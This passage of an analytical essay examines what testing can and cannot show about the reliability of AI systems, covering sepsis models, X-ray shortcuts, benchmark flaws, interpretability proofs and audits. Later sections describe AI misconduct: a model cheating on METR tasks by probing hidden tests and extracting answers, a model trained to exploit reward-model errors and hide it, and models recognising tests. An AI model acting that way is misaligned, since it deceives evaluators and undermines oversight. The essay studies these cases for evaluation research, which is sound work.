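| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 0.0003% |

Even the last row may not be reassuring for a system that many people use. A million clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 0.0003%, which would mean 300 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million requests a day.

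### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect an aircraft's critical systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this at 95% confidence. Running continuously, one machine would need about 342,000 years to log those hours and ten thousand machines would need about 34, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

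Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that it is therefore infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software statistically. They considered two ways around the problem. The first is to track how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, and extrapolate, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of a program that check one another. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers working separately often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that their programs fail independently at this level would take the testing that the extra version was supposed to avoid.

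In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the point in Bayesian terms. If someone considers every failure rate equally plausible at first, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is exactly one half. So 1,000 hours without failure justify only 50% confidence in 1,000 more, and far less confidence in a billion. Someone who is confident in a billion hours after such a short test must have been almost certain of the system's reliability before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as experience with similar products or careful development methods, could justify so much certainty.

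Both papers were about programs that people had written and could read, so opacity doesn't cause this limit. Being able to read a program helps when engineers can prove something about it that testing can't show, but most readable programs have no such proofs.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

For more ordinary reliability targets, running enough tests is usually much easier than making sure the tests resemble the conditions of use.

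Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors recognize it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

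In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical center. Its AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of the hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

The new hospital may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also changed what counted as a correct prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis. Singh's team used a definition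 closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from patients whose doctors had already acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it was less useful to doctors, who don't need an alert about something they have already noticed.

Later studies show more clearly that the model's accuracy also depends on the hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs from outside evaluations of the first Epic model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with 922,754 cases and reports an average AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between the results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict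 depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic could have tested the model on many more patients at its original three sites without discovering this.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Epic model as a penalized logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient. A person could follow such a model fairly easily if Epic published it. Its 2022 replacement combines the outputs of many decision trees and is harder to follow, but it did better at all four US health systems where the two were compared. Across 227,091 patient visits, the replacement had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, while the original had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

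This isn't evidence that complexity made the model reliable, because Epic also fixed problems with the original's design, and all four health systems adjusted the new model using data from their own past patients before using it. Wong and colleagues can't say how well the model would perform without that adjustment.

Even the better model behaved very differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, which seems right, but the model's alerts can affect the results of a local test. An alert may lead a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and the study used such orders to decide who had a suspected infection. The alerts could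 therefore make the model's predictions look correct. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the model, so the effect was probably small.

A test record can also go out of date when the system changes. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that people who work with a system gradually learn when to trust it, and that an update can make this knowledge wrong without their noticing. Studies of the first Epic model used alert thresholds of 5, 6 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 100. A nurse who remembered 8 as a worrying score would badly misread the second model's scores. Hospitals can't refuse all updates, because patients and treatments change too. But notifying users of every small change would make the important ones easy to miss, so Ferrario and Hatherley suggest setting thresholds for how much a system has to change before its users are told.

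### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

A model can also do well on a test by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example.

The researchers had 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new patients.

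| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined images than on either group alone because of how an AUC is calculated. An AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of the possible pairs from the two hospitals, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from the NIH. A system that used only the hospital where each image was taken would rank all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients purely by hospital, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

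A network can tell from an image which hospital it came from. A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Images differ between hospitals because, for example, technicians use different equipment and mark the left or right side of the body with different labels.

Zech and colleagues also tested the explanation experimentally. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the original two hospitals. When one hospital had far more pneumonia than the other, the network scored higher on new patients from those hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana.

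The original test set was large, and the patients in it were new to the network. Results on it failed to predict performance in Indiana because it contained the same link between hospital and disease as the training data. The network still had a higher AUC in Indiana than networks trained on Mount Sinai images alone (0.756) or NIH images alone (0.725). With only 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, these differences could be due to chance. But a buyer could have overestimated this network's performance by a wide margin and still have picked the best of the three.

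Two years later, many teams trying to detect COVID-19 made the problem worse by taking all their images of infected patients from one source and all their other images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also distinguished the sick from the healthy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and trained networks in the same way, using 408 images of COVID-19 patients, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler models lost just as much, so the problem wasn't specific to large networks.

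DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the networks were using the labels that mark left and right by swapping these labels between images of infected and uninfected patients. This changed the networks' estimates of who had COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. This kind of test doesn't require access to a network's weights, but the tester has to suspect the label first.

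Testing in another hospital is a good way to catch shortcuts, but it can miss some. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray in both of their collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. It would fail only in a place where the disease affected men and women equally, and by then doctors might have trusted it for years.

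### Fifty networks with the same score

The bank's two loan networks, one relying on income and the other on postcode, are hypothetical. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied real networks of this kind in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

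Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 copies on ordinary photographs, on deliberately damaged versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

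| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The 50 networks score almost identically on ordinary photographs. Their scores vary more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones, where a network two standard deviations below the average gets about 15% right and a network two above gets about 25%. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's score on the ordinary test and its scores on the damaged images. A buyer who chose the network with the best ordinary score would therefore learn almost nothing about how it would handle pixelated photographs.

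D'Amour and colleagues emphasize the differences between networks, but the drop in accuracy that all 50 share is much larger. Average accuracy falls by 56 points on pixelated images, which matters more to a buyer than a few points between one seed and another. A larger and better classifier in the same study averaged 55.5% on these images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, still about nine times as large as on its ordinary test.

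The same thing happened with a system meant for clinics. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again differing only in random choices. The networks' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera they hadn't seen in training than on the standard test. The researchers had only 287 photographs from that type of camera, but the difference was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007).

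Underspecification needs a different remedy from the usual kind of shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, so the most accurate network for those photographs had to use it. The developers needed different photographs, since changing the seed wouldn't have helped. With underspecification, training could just as easily have produced a network that handles pixelated images better, and the developer may be able to find one by training several networks and testing them in the right way.

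D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating what behavior the application requires and running stress tests for it. The bank could compare a network's accuracy in different neighborhoods or try the network on records from another city. It could also change only the postcode on an application and see whether the decision changes, which would quickly tell its two networks apart. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, uses clinicians' experience to address underspecification. This is sensible, because an experienced doctor can often say how a prediction should change when a test result gets worse, even if the data don't settle the question.

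These stress tests don't require knowledge of the internals, but each covers only what somebody thought to test. A network may pass them all while relying on something no doctor or banker would think of, such as the style of a label in the corner of an X-ray.

### When the answer key is wrong

The tests themselves can also be wrong, because testers make mistakes about which answers are correct. This is a minor problem for a check reader, but it has become serious for AI systems that write software, because a correct program can take many forms.

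SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard measure of how well AI models fix bugs. It contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden automatic tests. Engineers reviewed the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

By early 2026 the best score had crept up from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its older model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

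- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that didn't appear in the problem description, so the tests rejected correct programs that used any other name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them. Still, that is 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

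OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction, because the projects are public and their code ends up in training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, which it had learned from the project's release notes.

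Bad tests lower the score and leaked answers raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of about six points for 500 problems, but that margin covers only chance in which problems the test includes, not scoring mistakes or leaks into the training data.

After auditing an earlier coding benchmark, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves all the others and none of the broken ones scores 70%, so at least ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so incomplete that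 a partial fix can pass. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and isn't a neutral judge of them, but it published examples from its audit of the earlier benchmark that anyone can check.

### Three estimates for one model

Even with a sound answer key, testers may have to decide whether a passing answer should count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a model software tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours, and estimates the length of task the model completes half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon.

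METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in a larger share of its attempts than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

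METR's estimate depends almost entirely on what it does with these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

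None of the three rules is obviously right. An employer who wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure, since a program that only fools the tests is useless to her. But for someone who wants to know what the model can do, that rule may make 11.3 hours too low, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting every cheat as a success is the least defensible rule, because it credits the model with work it didn't do.

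METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend, not on its own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A tester who saw only which tasks the model passed would have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours. To do better, she has to examine how the model got its results, using the code it submitted, the files it opened and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. OpenAI gave METR access to the unedited reasoning. Even the lowest estimate accounts only for the cheating METR detected, so any cheating it missed still counts as honest success.

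METR could tell that the model had looked up the expected answer without knowing which calculation in its weights led it to do so, just as a teacher can catch a student copying without knowing anything about the student's brain. When people call a network opaque, they mean that they don't know how those calculations work.

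## What knowledge of the internals adds

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating without studying the calculations in its weights. Someone who understood those calculations would have a further kind of evidence. The usual argument for its value concerns cases that nobody has tested:

1. A test measures how often a system succeeds under the conditions from which the tester drew the cases.
2. The result carries over to other conditions only if they don't differ in a way that affects the system's success.
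3. A test record doesn't show which differences those are.
4. Someone who knows how the system reaches its answers knows which conditions its success depends on.
5. So she can check whether a new situation meets those conditions, and predict how the system will do there before anyone tries it.

Gao and colleagues did this when they predicted from the bracket circuit in their small Python model that long lists would cause mistakes.

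Premise 3 is a little too strong, because testers can vary the conditions. If a classifier does well in all 20 hospitals picked at random from a large group, its developer can be 95% confident that it would do well in at least 86% of the group, even if she has no idea why. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). But this doesn't show how the classifier would do with a scanner that goes on sale next year, since none of the 20 hospitals had one.

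Premise 4 obscures the fact that predicting a failure takes much less knowledge than predicting a success. If a bank knows that its check reader finds the amount by its position on the form, it can expect trouble when it moves the amount, even if it understands nothing else about the network. To predict that the reader will work on a new form that keeps the amount in place, the bank would need to know that none of the other changes matter, which requires a nearly complete account of the network. Nobody has such an account for a large network, so for now knowledge of internals is more useful for predicting failures than for showing that a system will work.

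### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have debated a similar claim since 2007, when Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing causation in medicine normally requires evidence of both a correlation, such as more lung cancer among smokers, and a mechanism that could produce it.

A standard example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands in 1847. About 11% of the mothers there had died in 1846, but only 1.3% died in 1848. Many doctors still rejected his explanation, partly because they had no accepted account of how traces of corpses on a doctor's hands could cause a fever. The example fits the thesis as a description of how doctors think, but it is weak support for the thesis as advice, since those doctors were wrong and women died as a result.

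Defenders reply that researchers need evidence that some mechanism exists, but don't need to know its details. A good randomized trial can provide that evidence by ruling out other explanations for a correlation. This reply makes the thesis more plausible and explains why doctors could accept aspirin, but it also makes the thesis less useful to people who want to look inside networks. A system that had done well in such a trial might satisfy the thesis while remaining completely opaque.

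Understanding one mechanism in a system is not enough to show that the system is reliable. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such beats were associated with sudden death. A trial then found that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they also had other effects that increased the risk of death. Similarly, a developer who has found one sensible calculation in a network may not know what else the network does.

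Doctors also use mechanisms to decide whether a trial's result applies to people who weren't in it, such as children. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls one difficulty with this the extrapolator's circle. To know that the mechanism works the same way in children, researchers may have to study children, which would make the trial of adults largely unnecessary. Networks largely avoid this problem because a copy in a second hospital has exactly the same weights as the original. Only the inputs and their relation to the right answers can differ, and the hospital can often check the relevant difference easily, for example by seeing how its technicians label X-rays. A network's mechanism, if anyone can work it out, should therefore be easier to extrapolate from than a drug's.

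### Answers that could easily have been wrong

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that an accurate system can give people true beliefs without giving them knowledge. He thus offers a philosophical reason to care about how a system gets its answers.

His comparison is with a stopped clock. Someone who sees it reading 8:14, when it happens to be 8:14, has a true belief and a good reason for it. But she doesn't know the time, because a minute later she would have believed the same thing and been wrong. Philosophers call a belief safe if it couldn't easily have been wrong, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the person would still hold it.

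Vandenburgh applies this to the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied. He imagines a fairly accurate network that relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. Even when it diagnoses an infected patient correctly, it might have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient positioned the same way, so the belief that the patient is infected isn't safe.

An explanation of the model's output can help someone find such cases. If it highlights the area above the shoulders, she can make an image that combines that background with healthy lungs and see what the model does. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar, and their networks performed worse on the combined images. Running the model on these images is an ordinary test of behavior, so the explanation helps by suggesting what to test. This is very useful because an image has far too many features for anyone to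 try every combination.

A suspicious explanation can also be a false alarm. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to say whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. When x and y are both 1, z is 1.3, and a fair explanation would give y some of the credit. But if y had been 0, z would have been 1 and the answer would have been the same. When x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is. The model uses an irrelevant input and never makes a mistake.

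The same model can also be safe in one place and unsafe in another. If it mistakes SARS for COVID-19, its diagnoses may be safe in a city without SARS, but none are safe in a hospital with many SARS patients. Studying the model could reveal this confusion, but the hospital has to know how common SARS is among its patients to tell whether the confusion matters.

Vandenburgh goes further and argues that people should trust an algorithm only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He supports this with a hypothetical court case about a bus crash, in which the fact that one company runs 80% of the city's buses isn't enough on its own to hold it liable. This seems right about courts, but a bank that lends to people with a 90% chance of repaying doesn't need to know that any particular borrower will repay, as long as the 90% figure is accurate. It is more useful to make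 the more modest point that a system is a poor choice for new conditions if its correct answers depend on circumstances that could easily change. Durán could accept this without mentioning knowledge, since he already defines reliability by how a system would do over an appropriate range of cases.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network. But another program had learned readable rules from the same kind of data, and one of them was that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die.

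Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. Hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care more than offset the added risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

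In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had trained that network, and several colleagues published a new analysis of records from about 14,000 patients, with 46 facts about each. Their model adds up a separate contribution from each fact, plus contributions from some pairs of facts, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The model again associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also get care quickly. Doctors could correct or remove the asthma graph. The model's AUC was 0.86, slightly better than a random forest's 0.85, so in this case the researchers didn't have to give up accuracy to get a model they could read.

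A test set from the same hospitals would have rewarded the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it includes 1,000 patients with asthma. In intensive care 5% of them die, but 15% would die at home. Model A predicts a 5% risk for each of them and model B predicts 15%. A common way to score such predictions is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0, and lower scores are better:

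- Model A scores 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.
- Model B scores 0.05 × 0.85² + 0.95 × 0.15² = 0.0575.

So A does better on the test. If the hospital then uses A to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home all 1,000, and about 150 die instead of 50.

Testing on more patients wouldn't help, because the records contain hardly any patients with asthma whom doctors sent home. Testing at another hospital probably wouldn't help either, since doctors there also give these patients extra care. Model A correctly predicts who dies under the usual treatment, but the hospital wants to know who would die without it.

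This case doesn't quite show that we need to see inside models, though people often cite it for that. The researchers in the 1990s inferred that the neural network had probably learned the asthma pattern, but they never found it there. They could have checked by giving the network the same patient's record with and without asthma, or noticed the problem in a simple table of death rates for each condition. The readable model helped because it displayed all the patterns together, so doctors could notice one they hadn't thought to look for. They also needed to know something about asthma, because the graph would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't.

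### Proofs about a small network

A person who understands a network well enough might be able to prove that it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on the very simple task of outputting the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers with different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

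The network has only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof treats the network as a black box and gives its exact accuracy. It is infeasible for a language model, because with 50,000 possible tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits.

Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism. They found that the network gives each number a weight, called attention, that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by one. It then copies the number with the most attention. The copying is less dependable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

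One of their proofs relies on the network's calculation splitting into a few separate paths. Because of this structure, the network must be correct on an input such as 5, 20, 50, 31 if it is correct on certain simpler inputs. These keep the same largest number and the same last number, and contain at most one other value, as in 5, 5, 50, 31. The computer then has to check only the simpler inputs.

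Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Because the network gives little attention to numbers far below the largest, a proof can group them and assume the worst case for the group. It can also replace a large table of attention scores with a much simpler one that depends only on the size of each number.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
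| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next saves much less work and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The guarantees fall because a proof has to cover the worst possible behavior of every part it doesn't explain. The refinement in the last two rows separates a varying quantity into its average and a small remainder, so that the proof has to cover the worst case only for the remainder. This doubles the guarantee and adds almost no work.

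The quality of the explanation matters as well as the length of the proof. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size, which is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fit the assumption more closely. The clearest of these trends explained about 41% of the variation.

The main obstacle is how unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose a network has 100 steps, and a simplified description of each is wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total error will usually be around 1 or less. Without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total error of 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real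 one, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, which would be a serious problem for networks with many layers. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

Sampling is currently a much more efficient way than proof to establish average accuracy. A tester who ran one of these networks on 10,000 random inputs and measured 99.92% accuracy could be 95% confident that the true figure was at least 99.85%, without understanding how the network works. A proof offers certainty instead of 95% confidence, which could matter for the extremely rare failures that aviation regulators worry about. But a proof requires a precise statement of the right answer for every input, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but which nobody has for detecting pneumonia.

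Later work has mostly used the method to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more faithful account of a network should give a tighter guarantee with a shorter proof. In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on a problem from abstract algebra. Other researchers had already explained these networks in two different ways, but Wu's team couldn't get a useful guarantee from either explanation. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time brute force took. Although these networks are also tiny, this is a good use for proofs, since an explanation that sounds right but guarantees nothing probably leaves something out.

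### Looking for a hidden objective

Nobody has proofs like these for a large language model, so the case for studying its internals rests on experiments. Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) and wrote that it isn't clear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioral methods miss.

In the best-known experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to have an objective that its developers wouldn't want (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They then asked four teams who knew nothing about this training to find out what was wrong with the model.

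The objective was to get high scores from reward models, programs trained to imitate human ratings and used to train chatbots. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these mistakes and for not revealing that it did so.

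The model also began to exploit the other five. When researchers gave it a news article about a newly discovered mistake, such as a preference for blocks of code, it sometimes exploited that one too. The extrapolation argument applies well here. Someone would have expected the code blocks from knowing the objective, but not from a list of the 47 behaviors. Knowing the objective doesn't require knowing anything about the weights, because Marks and colleagues define an objective by how a model behaves across many situations.

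Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, which included about 450 of the invented documents among 4.5 million texts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies.

| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Leading prompts and internal features | 31 |
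| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Leading prompts and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Didn't find them | Over 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many components, called features, each tending to be active on a particular kind of text. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these was also active on the invented documents, so the researcher read them and found the answer in 90 minutes.

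This success did not come from the internals, because Team 3 had the weights but in practice never used them. The team made the model begin its replies with words that suggested private notes, and some of the replies mentioned reward models. It first found the documents by searching for an unusual name that recurred in them by an accident of the experiment, but it was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

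Marks and colleagues also discovered later that Team 1 hadn't needed the model. They used a small, unrelated language model to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The successful teams may therefore have benefited more from the data than from the weights. Team 4, which failed, had neither, and no team had the weights without the data, so comparing the teams can't show how much each contributed. Researchers have since reported that automated auditors using internal readings can sometimes succeed without the training data, which is better evidence for the value of internals.

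Examining features revealed some things that the search missed. When the model processed a conversation in which it had put chocolate in a recipe, a feature connected with reward-model mistakes could become active even though the conversation never mentioned reward models. Out of a million features, 83 were also active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation, and two of those concerned reward-model mistakes. A search for similar texts can't find this connection, because the marker has no meaning to compare. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these comparisons, and they aren't sure that an auditor would have tried the same things.

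They conclude that interpretability can help with such audits in principle, but that they would need more blind experiments to be confident that it helps in practice. That seems fair, because there were only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, so the hours in the table are weak evidence about which method is faster. The task may also have been too easy for teams with the data, because a real unwanted objective might not be written down in any document. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model and its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could try their own methods.

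### When a model recognizes a test

A test can also mislead because the model detects that it is a test. A restaurant whose staff recognize the health inspector can pass every inspection, and more visits from the same inspector won't show how they treat other customers. Similarly, a larger test set doesn't help if the model can detect that every case in it is a test.

Researchers can ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested, but *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that the question itself suggests a test. They can also read the model's written reasoning, but according to *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a model may behave differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention them. The weakness of both methods is one of the stronger arguments for examining internal states.

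Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, recognized that it was being tested. The model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, covers simulated conversations designed to reveal bad behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator examined each conversation with the tools, and a judge then scored the signs of test recognition from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

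Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. Anyone who can read the model's text can measure voiced suspicion, but the 43% figure required access to the internals, so outsiders can't check it. The figure also depends on the tools and the judge being right.

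cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behavior. This is the number a buyer would want. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10 of 1,000 test conversations and recognizes 430 of them as tests. If all 10 failures are among the other 570, the failure rate when it doesn't recognize a test is 1.75%, not 1%. That would be a better guess about real use, provided the two groups of conversations are otherwise similar. If the failures are spread evenly, recognition may not matter much. Anthropic's readings would let it make this comparison, and it should publish the result.

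Two OpenAI researchers measured the effect more directly, without looking at internals. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how six models behaved in a test of whether the models respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from anonymized records of real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This was a surprise because the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognize a test.

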